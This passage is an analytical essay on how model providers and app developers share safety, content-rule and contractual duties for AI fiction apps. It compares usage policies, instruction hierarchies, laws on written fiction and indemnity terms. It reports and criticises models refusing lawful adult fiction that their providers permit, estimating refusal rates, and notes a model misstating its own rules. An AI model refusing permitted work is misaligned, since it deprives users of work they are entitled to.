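They recommend combining these in stages. Governments should issue voluntary guidance now. Among other things, it would ask providers to warn developers whose changes appear to have increased a risk, and ask developers to report incidents to the provider. Any later regulation of providers should require them to consider how others might modify their models.

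Developers would face direct duties only later, and only if modified models still caused enough harm. The rules would then cover only developers who had adapted an already regulated model and either knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards or had other reasons to expect an unacceptable risk. These developers would have to register with an authority and show that the change was safe enough or that they had dealt with the danger.

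Williams and colleagues admit that there are surprisingly few verified examples of concrete harm from adapted models, so their case rests on reasoning about incentives and on laboratory demonstrations that safeguards can fail. They are also mostly concerned with dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and most fiction apps would probably never meet their conditions for regulation. Their general division of responsibility is still useful for fiction apps. The provider takes the lead on the model's dangers, and the developer takes on more responsibility when it loosens a safeguard. Anthropic's argument is compatible with this division as long as it covers only the risks that a product adds.

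### When each company relies on the other

Even a sensible division can leave a duty undone, because when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Philosophers and political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Thompson adds that people who share responsibility are less likely to notice their own part, and that if no one or everyone is responsible, probably no one will act.

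FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, built a talking teddy bear called Kumma on an OpenAI model. The consumer group PIRG found that the bear gave unsafe advice about matches and discussed sexual matters in depth. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy already had a duty to follow those policies, but OpenAI suspended it only after outside testers found the problems.

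PIRG later tested how developers sign up for access to models. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive vetting questions. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. Asking takes little effort and gives the provider an answer to check later, though a careless developer can give a false one.

A company may also neglect a duty because it is more profitable to rely on the other company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game. A provider first brings a model to some level of safety, and a developer then adds more. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and its costs rise with the square of that amount. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies divide the revenue.

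The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. Each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which the companies split equally, and the cost of adding safety is the square of the amount added.

| Legal minimum | Provider adds | Developer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the finished app only | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
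| 1.1 for the model and 2.2 for the app | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

If only the app has to meet a safety minimum, the provider spends nothing on safety because it knows the developer must reach 1.8 anyway. The app ends up less safe than it was without any rule, and the developer loses most of its profit. If suitable minimums apply to both companies, the product is safer and both earn more.

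Laufer and colleagues show that the backfiring effect occurs across a wide range of settings, as long as the provider would have invested something in safety without the rule. They assume that customers pay for safety, which may not hold for fiction, where some safeguards drive customers away. Still, their result suggests that a usage policy that puts a duty entirely on developers could tempt a provider to do less itself.

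Honest misunderstanding can cause the same problem. Suppose that in 200 of the example app's daily turns a user is in real distress. The provider's model and the developer's check each recognise 90% of these cases, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 2 cases a day. If each company trusts the other and lets its detection decline until it recognises only half, they miss 50 a day. Neither company sees anything wrong, because a missed case doesn't appear in its logs. Both totals are higher if the two systems tend to miss the same cases.

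Complaints to an app's developer might reveal the gap if they reached the provider, but in 2021 *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* observed that there was no established way for this to happen. The table below therefore lists passing on such information as a separate duty.

Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands is to appoint particular people to oversee the structure and correct it. He concedes that this means adding more hands, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". Each company behind the example app should therefore name a person for every duty it leads or supports, even if a small developer names the same person each time.

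That person also needs suitable evidence. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) separates the safety case for a general-purpose model from the case for the whole system around it. The model's safety case draws on evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). A provider's good test results do not show that an app is safe with its own system prompt and readers.

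### The duties for the example app

Three duties fall on both the model provider and the app maker. US platforms that know of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it, so neither company should assume that the other's report is enough. Each company also has to protect its own copy of the stories and tell the other any news it learns first.

| Duty | Who leads | Who supports | Evidence |
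|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse illegal material | Provider | Developer, by not weakening refusals in the system prompt | Evaluation and red-team results for the model version in use |
| Set the rules for lawful adult fiction | Developer, within the provider's limits | Provider, by publishing its fixed rules in advance | Dated public rules and a record of who approved each change |
| Filter out sexual content about children | Provider | Developer, by switching the filter on and reporting errors | Miss and false-positive rates measured on fiction |
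| Keep minors from opening accounts | Developer | App store, if it knows the customer's age | Share of accounts checked and results of test sign-ups |
| Respond to a reader in distress | Developer | Provider, through the model's training | Test stories run with the live system prompt after every model change |
| Detect dangerous information and misuse across many accounts | Provider | Developer, by helping to trace the account | Log of alerts, with the action taken and the time it took |
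| Report apparent child sexual abuse material | Each company, for what it finds | The other company, by preserving relevant records where the law allows | Receipts for reports to NCMEC or another authority |
| Correct wrongful blocks and bans | Developer | Provider, when its filter or suspension was the cause | Number of appeals, response times and share of decisions reversed |
| Review published stories and complaints from people in them | Developer | Provider, if the complaint reveals a fault in the model | A complaint form open to non-customers and a log of outcomes |
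| Protect stored stories | Each company, for its own copy | The other company, by sending or keeping no more than it needs | Security tests, access logs and deletion records |
| Pass on model changes, incidents and complaints | Provider for model changes; developer for incidents and complaints | The company that receives the message, by confirming and acting on it | Named contacts and a dated reply to a test message |

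## Setting the content rules for generated stories

A developer can decide what fiction an app offers to adults, within the limits that the law and the model provider set. The model may still refuse a story that both allow.

### The law, the usage policy and the model

The law applies to everyone who handles a story, and it differs between countries. A usage policy is a provider's published rules on what its models may be used for, and customers accept it in their contract. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes the company's usage policy from the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI uses the policy to govern its customers and the Spec to guide training and testing, but a model's output can differ from both.

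Sometimes a model refuses a story that its provider permits. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match its Model Spec. The company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so training may not have caught up. Training can also have unintended effects, and it can't cover every situation. Fiction is especially likely to produce situations that the trainers did not foresee.

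A model may also write a scene that the usage policy forbids. This is riskier for the developer than a model refusing a scene the policy allows, because the provider can still suspend the app for it. A developer therefore can't tell from a successful test whether the provider allows a scene.

### What the usage policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, contain no general ban on sexual fiction about consenting adults. Anthropic has been stricter. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) banned any depiction of sex acts and "erotic chats". Anthropic has since replaced that policy, but the September 2025 version kept the ban on sexually explicit content.

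Google applies its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy to developers who use its Gemini models. The December 2024 version bans sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but Google may make exceptions for artistic, educational, documentary or scientific work. Developers can loosen some of the Gemini API's filters, and can switch off the one for sexual content, but the policy still applies.

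Developers get open-weight models under a licence rather than through a service that the provider monitors. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, which does not list adult erotica among its prohibitions. This licence matters to AI Dungeon because one of the game's models, Hermes 3, is built on Llama 3.1. DeepSeek has released several of its models under the MIT licence, a software licence with no content rules. A developer using one of those models has to consider only the law, the rules of the companies that host the model or sell the app, and its own judgement.

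| Subject | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, June 2024 (since replaced) | Google, December 2024 | Meta, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex between adults | No general ban; bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | Bans sex acts, fetish content and erotic chats | Bans content made for sexual gratification, with possible artistic exceptions | No general ban; bans sexual solicitation |
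| Sexualised minors | Bans abuse material and any sexualisation of children | Bans abuse material, fetishising minors and any depiction of child abuse | Bans content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation | Bans child exploitation content |
| Graphic violence | Bans use for violence or terrorism | Bans depicting graphic violence or gratuitous gore | Bans facilitating or inciting violence | Bans inciting or promoting violence |
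| Self-harm | Bans promoting or facilitating it | Bans facilitating or concealing it | Bans facilitating it | Bans promoting or facilitating it |
| Real people | Bans harassment, defamation and confusing use of a likeness without consent | Bans harassment and falsely attributing content to someone | Bans harassment and deceptive impersonation | Bans harassment, defamation and unauthorised impersonation |

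The verbs in these rules matter a great deal to novelists. A novel about a suicide depicts self-harm but doesn't have to promote or facilitate it, so it can comply with all four policies. Anthropic's 2024 rule on violence was much broader because it covered depiction. The same policy banned gory content "inspired by real acts of violence", which, read literally, would include most novels about real wars.

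OpenAI's ban on sexual violence is harder to interpret. It appears in a list of things customers cannot use the services "for", alongside threats and weapons development. It is unclear whether that wording covers a novel in which a character survives a rape. A developer whose app depends on such stories should ask OpenAI for a written answer before launch. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners, although its example is national security work.

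OpenAI's policy prohibits using a real person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. A satire that puts the president on the moon would probably be allowed. A realistic story that accuses a named neighbour of a crime might be defamatory, and it might also count as harassment if the author sends it around the neighbourhood. The policy also restricts what under-18s may see, regardless of what adults are allowed to see.

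### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI published the latest version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the revision organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

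OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command. Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the order adopted in September 2025, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root replaced an older top level called "platform". OpenAI reserves the root and system levels for rules that neither developers nor users can override. Despite its name, a fiction app's system prompt has only developer authority.

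Suppose the example app's system prompt asks for gentle village mysteries without gore. A user who requests a gruesome murder should get a gentler one, because the developer outranks the user. If the user wants a rude narrator and the system prompt doesn't mention manners, the user's request overrides OpenAI's default politeness. Politeness is an adjustable default, a model behaviour that the developer or user may change within the provider's limits, whereas a fixed rule is one that neither can switch off.

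OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) also sorts disallowed content into three groups. The "prohibited" group contains only sexual content involving minors, whether real or fictional. The model must never write such content, or edit or translate it for a user who already has it. No message from a developer or from OpenAI's own system level can allow it.

Restricted content includes detailed instructions for causing harm and sensitive personal data. The model may sometimes transform restricted material that the user supplies, for instance by translating it, but may not create it, even for historical or informational purposes. Sensitive content includes erotica and gore, and the model may produce it only in suitable contexts, such as medicine, education or history. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarises an earlier version in which the model could also transform sensitive text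 that a user provided. Under that rule, a novelist would be more likely to get help editing a finished love scene than to have the model write one.

These categories probably still describe OpenAI's approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or a reader how to handle difficult cases. Fiction apps produce difficult cases constantly, so their developers can't rely on the examples alone.

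### Erotica and the postponed adult mode

OpenAI has considered permitting erotica since at least 2024. The first Model Spec prohibited models from producing it. However, Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes a comment in the same document that OpenAI was exploring whether to allow it "in age-appropriate contexts" through ChatGPT and the API, which developers use.

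In October 2025, Sam Altman promised an adult mode for ChatGPT, planned for December. OpenAI missed that date and then postponed the feature again to finish more important upgrades, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Some users thought the announcement had already changed what the model would write. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, that ChatGPT still said it would never produce explicit content. A model's description of its own rules is weak evidence because it may be wrong or out of date, but the product certainly didn't match what the user understood from the announcement.

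OpenAI planned adult mode for its own app, so the delay does not by itself determine what other developers can offer. The current usage policy lets a developer ask for an explicit scene between consenting adults, but does not guarantee that the model will write one. The 2025 Spec allowed the model to write erotica only in limited contexts, and a system prompt cannot override a rule that OpenAI places above the developer.

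Testing can show how often the model refuses. Suppose the example app's developer tries 200 love scenes that the policy allows, using the live system prompt, and the model refuses 30. The measured refusal rate is 15%, and given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%. If one in twenty of the app's 2 million daily turns are in such scenes, users would see between 10,000 and 20,000 refusals a day. Few romance readers would keep paying for an app that refused this often. The developer would also have to repeat the test whenever OpenAI changed the model.

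### What Anthropic lets developers change

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to developers (called "operators"), and then to users, though the ranking is not strict. Claude should follow an operator's unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it.

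Within Anthropic's rules, a developer can switch Claude's default behaviours on or off and decide whether users can change them. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who asks for depictions of violence in a fiction-writing app. Claude should still use judgement, for instance if the user appears to be a minor. No instruction can override the constitution's hard constraints, one of which forbids generating child sexual abuse material.

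A developer's changes must also comply with Anthropic's usage policy, so a system prompt that declares every user an adult cannot unlock erotica while the policy forbids it. The ban is in the contract, so it applies even if the model writes the scene. OpenAI's policy leaves room for adult erotica, so the main obstacle there is uncertainty about whether the model will write it.

### Written fiction about minors in criminal law

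Every provider in the table bans sexual content about children. The criminal law on purely written stories varies much more.

US federal child pornography statutes cover visual depictions, but a written story can still be a crime if it is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a jury has to decide whether the work appeals to a prurient interest, whether it describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and whether the whole work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that a book with no pictures can be obscene.

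The Supreme Court ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may possess obscene material in their homes. That protection does not cover sending it to others, and a fiction app sends every story turn over the internet. Prosecutions over text alone are uncommon, but in *United States v. Arthur* (2022) a federal appeals court upheld most of a website operator's convictions, including some for written stories about children.

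Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code explicitly covers written material that advocates illegal sexual activity with someone under 18, or whose dominant characteristic is describing such activity for a sexual purpose. The law allows a defence if the work has a legitimate purpose related to art, among other fields, and poses no undue risk of harm to minors. This defence does not prevent a prosecution. Canadian authorities charged the horror novelist Yvan Godbout over a passage in a published novel, and a Quebec judge acquitted him in 2020.

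In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada made an exception for material that a person creates alone and keeps solely for private use. It is doubtful that a story written with a hosted model would qualify, because the model wrote part of it and at least two companies' computers received the text.

Australia's federal Criminal Code also covers material that describes a person who is, or is implied to be, under 18 in a sexual context, if reasonable people would find the material offensive in all the circumstances. A court considers literary or artistic merit when it decides whether something is offensive. Someone who obtains such material over the internet can commit an offence by possessing it.

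A provider that tried to follow each of these countries' laws exactly would need to know the user's location, the rest of the story and its purpose. It often doesn't know the location, and it can't apply the American test to a single turn because that test considers the whole work. A model also has to respond in seconds, while a court may spend days deciding whether a novel has serious value.

A stricter worldwide rule avoids these problems and limits literature fairly little. The provider also has its own reasons for such a rule, since its computers would produce the text. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, so it would be odd for its models to write similar material on request. The rule excludes some fiction that an American jury would find lawful, but a novelist can still write about abuse and its consequences without sexual detail. OpenAI gives that as an example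 of what the model should offer instead.

### Four borderline stories

An adult user asks for a war novel scene set in a field hospital after a bombardment, including the wounds. Violence in a serious novel is lawful in all three countries, and OpenAI's policy forbids using its services for violence but does not forbid writing about it. The Spec treats gore as sensitive content that depends on context, so a system prompt that describes an app for adult historical fiction should help. Claude's constitution would let the developer ask for the scene, although Anthropic's 2024 policy, read literally, would have forbidden it if the battle was real. If a model refuses or makes the wounds vague, the developer can reasonably adjust the system prompt or choose another model, because only the reader's taste is at stake.

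In an adult romance, a user may ask for a fully written sex scene between two characters in their thirties. This is ordinarily lawful for adult readers. OpenAI's policy permits it, Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids it, and Llama's licence leaves the choice to the developer. Under Google's policy, it may depend on whether the scene serves the novel or mainly sexual gratification, which is hard to judge from one turn. If the story later implies that a character is under 18, the fixed rule against sexual content about minors applies immediately, whatever age the user states. The developer should give the model both characters' ages on every turn, because a model that loses track of them in a long story may refuse a scene between two adults or, much worse, write one about a minor.

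An adult may want to write about being sexually abused as a child. A factual account without a sexual purpose is unlikely to break the law in any of the three countries. OpenAI's 2025 Spec lets the model discuss abuse in personal accounts of harm if the depiction is not graphic and the tone is factual. It doesn't clearly extend this to fictionalised accounts, but OpenAI's suggested alternative, a story about the psychological and legal consequences, comes close. Anthropic's 2024 policy banned depicting child abuse "of any form", which was broader than necessary here.

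The model may still refuse the survivor at the first mention of a child and an assault. A blunt refusal could hurt someone who has found it hard to tell the story at all. The developer can't loosen the fixed rule and shouldn't try, but it can make the refusal kinder by having the app explain what the model can help with, such as the disclosure to a sister, the trial or the years afterwards.

A user asks for a thriller in which a chemist poisons a business partner at dinner. Writing about the crime is lawful, and no policy in the table forbids murder in fiction. But the 2025 Spec restricts detailed, usable instructions for causing harm and makes no exception for context, so the restriction still applies when a character gives the instructions. The model can describe the chemist's nerves, the victim's collapse and the detective's mistake about the wine. It should leave out or invent the substance,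 dose and preparation. A developer who instructs the model to be "technically accurate" may cause more refusals for little gain.

### Who should decide what fiction people can write?

A provider that sets one rule for every app can enforce it consistently. If each app set its own rule on dangerous instructions, people who wanted such instructions would look for the most permissive app, and a careful developer's refusal would achieve little. The same is true of sexual content about children. Both harm people outside the app, who never agreed to its terms.

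For lawful fiction between adults, the argument favors letting developers set the rules, because readers can choose for themselves and a provider's mistakes affect more apps than one developer's. If a provider's rule wrongly stops one turn in 10,000, the example app loses 200 turns a day. Across 500 apps of that size, the same rule would stop 100,000 turns a day.

OpenAI accepts much of this argument. It compares AI to basic internet infrastructure and says it limits intellectual freedom only when a rule is necessary for the broad range of people who will use the models. This reasoning supports a ban on bomb-making instructions, but it is hard to see how it supports refusing a love scene in an app for adults. The difficulty of verifying every app's age checks justifies requiring evidence of those checks from developers who want erotica, but not refusing all of them.

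Critics object more broadly that a few companies would decide what fiction people can write. Providers can compare themselves to publishers, but a publisher that rejects a manuscript returns it unchanged, and the author can send it elsewhere. A model can soften a scene while writing it, and the user may never learn that this happened because of a rule. An author who learns to avoid refusals may also stop attempting certain scenes.

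Whether a few companies have that much power depends on the alternatives. The shift of roleplay traffic towards open-weight models on OpenRouter during 2025 suggests that many developers and users there had found alternatives. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also disagree about erotica, so it is hard to argue that they impose one taste. The objection currently seems stronger against payment companies and app stores, because an app that changes its model still has to deal with them. The objection to model providers would become stronger if open-weight models fell too far behind to write good stories, or if the main providers adopted the same restrictions.

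Providers could also consult the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of it where they did not. This is better than asking only employees, but OpenAI still chose which changes to make. A survey is also a poor way to settle taste in fiction. Even if most people dislike extreme horror, that is no reason to stop the minority who enjoy it, because the rest can read something else.

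Providers should therefore reserve fixed rules for illegal material, usable dangerous information and serious harm to real people, and make the remaining rules adjustable defaults. A provider may still decline to produce erotica because it doesn't want that business, but it should say that this is its own choice, not a safety requirement, and announce any change early enough for developers to switch providers. Providers should also publish which defaults a system prompt can change and how often their models refuse permitted scenes, since a developer choosing a model for a romance app can't learn either from a list of prohibited uses.

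## Choosing a model supplier and agreeing the contract

Suppliers differ in their content rules and in which safety tasks and legal costs they cover. A developer who changes supplier may have to start filtering content, checking for misuse or paying the costs of a lawsuit.

### Four ways to get a model

Each arrangement in the table adds duties to those in the row above it.

| Arrangement | Duties that move to the developer | Safeguards that disappear |
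|---|---|---|
| Hosted model direct from its provider | Choosing filter settings, checking ages, answering for users | None at first, though the provider can change them |
| Hosted model through an intermediary | Accepting each model's terms and settling disputes with each provider | A direct relationship with the provider, and sometimes its filters and monitoring |
| Open-weight model the developer runs | Filtering, detecting misuse across accounts, securing and updating the model | The provider's monitoring, its power to cut off the app, and any indemnity that came with the hosted service |
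| Model the developer trains | Screening training data, safety training, red teaming | Any other company's safety work on the model |

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) make even a developer who buys direct responsible for choosing suitable safety settings, and Google may review an app that loosens them. Google also forbids using the API in any app "likely to be accessed by" people under 18. A fiction app for teenagers therefore can't use the Gemini API, and an adult app that became popular in schools might have to stop using it. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 did allow minors to use the service with a parent's consent.

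A developer who buys through an intermediary may still have to satisfy the model's provider. AI21 Labs, for instance, sells its models on Amazon's Bedrock service, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* tells developers to check the seller's terms before using a model. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) makes the customer solely responsible for any breach of a model's terms. Either OpenRouter or the model's provider can then cut off access, possibly without notice, and the customer has to resolve the matter with the provider. Some of these providers also train on customers' text unless the customer opts out, so a developer who promises to keep users' stories private has to check for this.

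Intermediaries make it easy to switch to a backup model when the first one fails, but automatic switching can break a contract. If the example app sends 1% of its turns, or 20,000 a day, to a backup, and one in twenty of those belongs to a love scene, then 1,000 love-scene turns a day go to a model the developer may never have tested for them. A scene that OpenAI's policy permits could reach an Anthropic model, whose policy forbids it. The developer should pick a backup with similar rules or avoid sending it such scenes.

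An open-weight model has the advantages that it changes only when the developer changes it and that private stories can stay on the developer's own machines. The original safety training comes with the download, but further training can weaken it, and no outside company is watching for that. The licence is a weak substitute for monitoring. *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024), a Fortune investigation, reported that Meta can revoke a developer's licence and alert the police, but a Meta spokesperson gave no example of the company acting against anyone. Revoking a licence also doesn't delete the developer's copy of the model.

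If the example app pays a hosted provider a tenth of a cent per story turn, its bill is $730,000 a year. Under the earlier assumptions, building its own filter would cost $184,000 a year more than using a shared one. If the app ran its own model, it would have to save about a quarter of that bill to pay for the filter, before paying for the other extra duties. Buying a filter from an outside company, as AI Dungeon does, may be cheaper.

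Few fiction companies train a model from scratch. NovelAI, the competitor that gained from AI Dungeon's troubles, trained Kayra this way and released it in 2023, but it built a later model, Erato, on Meta's Llama 3. A developer that trains its own model also takes on a model provider's duties. Latitude's unsafe fine-tuning data shows how easily a small company can get even the first of those duties wrong.

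For a small team, a hosted model with the provider's filter is usually the safest choice, unless the provider forbids the kind of stories the app is meant to offer. In that case, the team can buy a filter separately and have another company host an open-weight model. The team should run a model itself only if it can assign a person to every duty it would take over.

### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

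Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required prior review and approval for any "model-access intermediary platform" or other service that lets third parties use its models directly. An application does not need approval solely because it uses an OpenAI model to power its features. The example app is exempt because its users get a story, not general access to the model.

Some fiction apps come closer to giving users direct access to the model. An app might let subscribers replace the system prompt and send whatever they like to an OpenAI model of their choice, or let scenario writers call the model from their own software. Such an app does more than use the model to power a feature, so describing it as a storytelling product may not exempt it. OpenAI's policy doesn't define direct access, so a developer planning either feature should ask the company first.

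OpenAI also used to vet ordinary apps. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their apps, relying on monitoring instead. The new rule brings back advance review only for companies whose customers OpenAI may be unable to see. The rule may also have a commercial purpose, because the same update tightened the ban on using OpenAI's output to train rival models, and an intermediary can hide who is doing that.

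A developer who reaches OpenAI's models through an intermediary should ask whether the intermediary has OpenAI's approval, since the app could lose the model if the intermediary loses access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let developers build products on its models but similarly forbid reselling the service without Anthropic's approval.

### How the contract divides risk

Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's services agreement divide risk in broadly similar ways. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 agreement with one dated January 1, 2026, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies, quotes several clauses from the new agreement that match the old one.

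Both companies hold the developer responsible for its users. Anthropic requires both developers and users to follow its usage policy, and makes the developer responsible for all activity under its account. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also covered people who reached the model through a developer's app. If one in 10,000 of the example app's daily users writes something forbidden, five people a day put the developer at risk of breaching its contract.

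Those five people have no contract with the provider, so the developer has to repeat the provider's prohibitions in its own terms of service. The terms should also explain that another company will receive the stories, and allow the developer to close an account. Anthropic also requires developers to warn users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. This warning is relevant even in a fiction app, because a reader might believe what a fictional doctor says about a real drug.

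An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a specified kind of claim. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend developers against claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. Neither extends that promise to claims over defamation, psychological injury or death.

The developer promises more in return. Anthropic's terms require the developer to cover claims related to what users type or to breaches of Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also covered any claim related to the developer's application, even if nobody had broken a rule. If the neighbour cast as a villain sued the developer and its supplier for defamation, OpenAI's wording would require the developer to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages awarded against OpenAI. Anthropic's terms would probably have a similar result, because a user typed the neighbour's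 name. However, the developer would not have to pay to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law.

Even the copyright promise has gaps that matter for fiction. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent they arise from users' text, from the developer's changes to the output, or from combining the output with other content. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the protection if anyone modified the output, if the developer or user should have known it was likely to infringe, or if either of them ignored or disabled a relevant filter or safety feature.

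In an interactive story, users supply half the text and often edit the rest. A user who requests a new adventure for a film studio's superhero has supplied the character and should probably have known who owned it. The indemnity is therefore most useful when the model copies a protected passage without being asked and nobody edits the output. It is less clear whether a developer who switches off a violence filter would lose the indemnity, because OpenAI does not define a "relevant" safety feature.

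These terms also appear outside fiction. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. Providers consistently gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for its correctness and legality, but indemnities and liability caps varied. Several of the documents were consumer terms, so the study is better evidence of common practice among providers than of the terms a fiction developer would be offered.

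Both providers' contracts also cap what the developer and the provider can owe each other at the amount the developer paid in the previous 12 months, which is $730,000 for the example app. They generally exclude lost profits. The caps do not apply to indemnities, so the developer could owe several million dollars for a lawsuit over its stories, while its claim against the provider for an ordinary breach would be limited to $730,000. The provider's copyright indemnity is also uncapped, but it covers far fewer of the things that can go wrong in a story.

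The developer of a story game that runs inside ChatGPT gets much worse terms. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) limit OpenAI's total liability to $100, and only the developer gives an indemnity.

Most apps are probably more likely to be suspended than sued. Anthropic may suspend an app if it reasonably believes that any user is violating its usage policy. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice, but accepts no liability for the developer's losses. If the example app earns $500,000 a month and closes for ten days, it might have to refund about $165,000 and could recover none of it from Anthropic. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, OpenAI could first ask the developer to suspend the offending user, but it could also suspend the whole app for a policy violation.

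Developers get less protection against changes in the model. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of most new terms, but none of its notice clauses covers a change in how a model writes. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised an email if an update "materially reduces" the service's functionality. The developer then had five business days to decide whether to leave, which is a short time to test a replacement, and had to give 30 days' notice. The maker of a romance app might consider a doubled refusal rate a material reduction, while OpenAI might call it a safety improvement.

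Some customers get better terms. In April 2026, the US government approved a version of OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies. It removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and lifts the liability cap for deaths and injuries caused by OpenAI's negligence. OpenAI can suspend the service only if the law requires it or there is a security emergency. These terms partly reflect federal law, not just bargaining power, since agencies generally can't promise open-ended indemnities. But the agreement shows that OpenAI can do business without some of its standard protections.

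A developer with enough business to negotiate should ask to indemnify the supplier only for what the developer controls, and for the model version it uses to stay available long enough to test the next one. A developer without that leverage can at least keep a second supplier ready.

### What a contract cannot do

The neighbour in the story never agreed to the contract, so neither its liability cap nor its arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, limits what the neighbour can claim. A court can hold either company liable, and the contract then determines only whether one must reimburse the other.

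Reimbursement also depends on whether the developer has the money. If a court orders the provider to pay $5 million and the developer has $400,000 and no insurance, the indemnity leaves the provider $4.6 million short. If only the developer is liable, the injured neighbour bears that shortfall. An injured person may therefore have good reason to sue the provider as well. A provider that relies on indemnities from small developers should check whether those developers are insured.

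A developer's inability to pay has one useful effect, which is that a provider that knows about it still has a reason to keep its own safeguards working. A provider that expects the developer to pay for everything has less reason to prevent harm, much as in the game that Laufer and colleagues described.

A contract also can't make an illegal story lawful or remove a duty that the law places on both companies. If both must report the child sexual abuse material they know about, a clause assigning all reports to the developer doesn't excuse the provider from reporting.

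### Do strict rules push fiction apps towards less supervised models?

Critics of strict content rules argue that if a provider refuses adult fiction, the app will switch to an open-weight model, and nobody outside the app will check its content for anything, including sexual content about children. If they are right, banning lawful adult fiction could weaken enforcement against illegal content.

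The events of 2021 fit this account. NovelAI's chat server grew quickly after AI Dungeon introduced its filter, and Latitude later moved to open-weight models. But players had several other grievances that week, and a better filter enforcing the same rule might have kept many of them. Joining a chat server is also easier than moving a subscription, so the server's growth is better evidence of interest in a competitor than of lasting departures.

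Weiss and Sternlicht interviewed 18 AI developers and founders and found more direct evidence of motive. The founder of Chub AI, a role-play site, said he built it because a competitor refused to "allow certain things". Chub launched its own chat service on Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023, and by January 2024 the founder claimed more than $1 million in annualised revenue. Chub's homepage advertised to people OpenAI had banned.

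Founders also described what attracted them to the new models. Chub's founder pointed to Llama 2's licence for commercial use, while the creator of Allie, an uncensored chatbot, cited Llama's relative sophistication, its lack of moderation and the many developers working with it. Eight services, including Janitor AI, had used Meta's models. Yet Janitor AI's founder, Jan Zoltkowski, called OpenAI's GPT-4 the best competing chatbot for companions if prompted correctly. This suggests that some developers would have preferred a supervised model, although Zoltkowski did not say that Janitor AI used another model because of OpenAI's rules.

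The investigation is good evidence that provider rules motivated some founders. It can't show how common this was, because Weiss and Sternlicht were looking for uncensored services and so were unlikely to find developers who accepted the rules or abandoned their plans because of them. The founders also had a reason to present their products as a response to other companies' restrictions.

When strict rules push users to other services, the kind of content that moves with them matters as much as the amount. Weiss and Sternlicht found that Chub's most popular scenarios involved sexual content about minors, and its founder said he did not moderate the prompts behind the role play. No provider should relax its fixed rule against such content to win back those users. The risk of displacement can support looser rules only for lawful fiction, where a developer might otherwise give up the provider's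 additional safeguards to offer an ordinary love scene.

The OpenRouter figures cover much more activity but reveal less about motive. They show roleplay moving towards open-weight models during 2025. Anthropic banned explicit sexual content before and after this shift, so its ban alone can't explain the timing. Cheaper or better open-weight models could have caused the shift. The ban might still have mattered if developers had long wanted to leave but lacked a good alternative until then.

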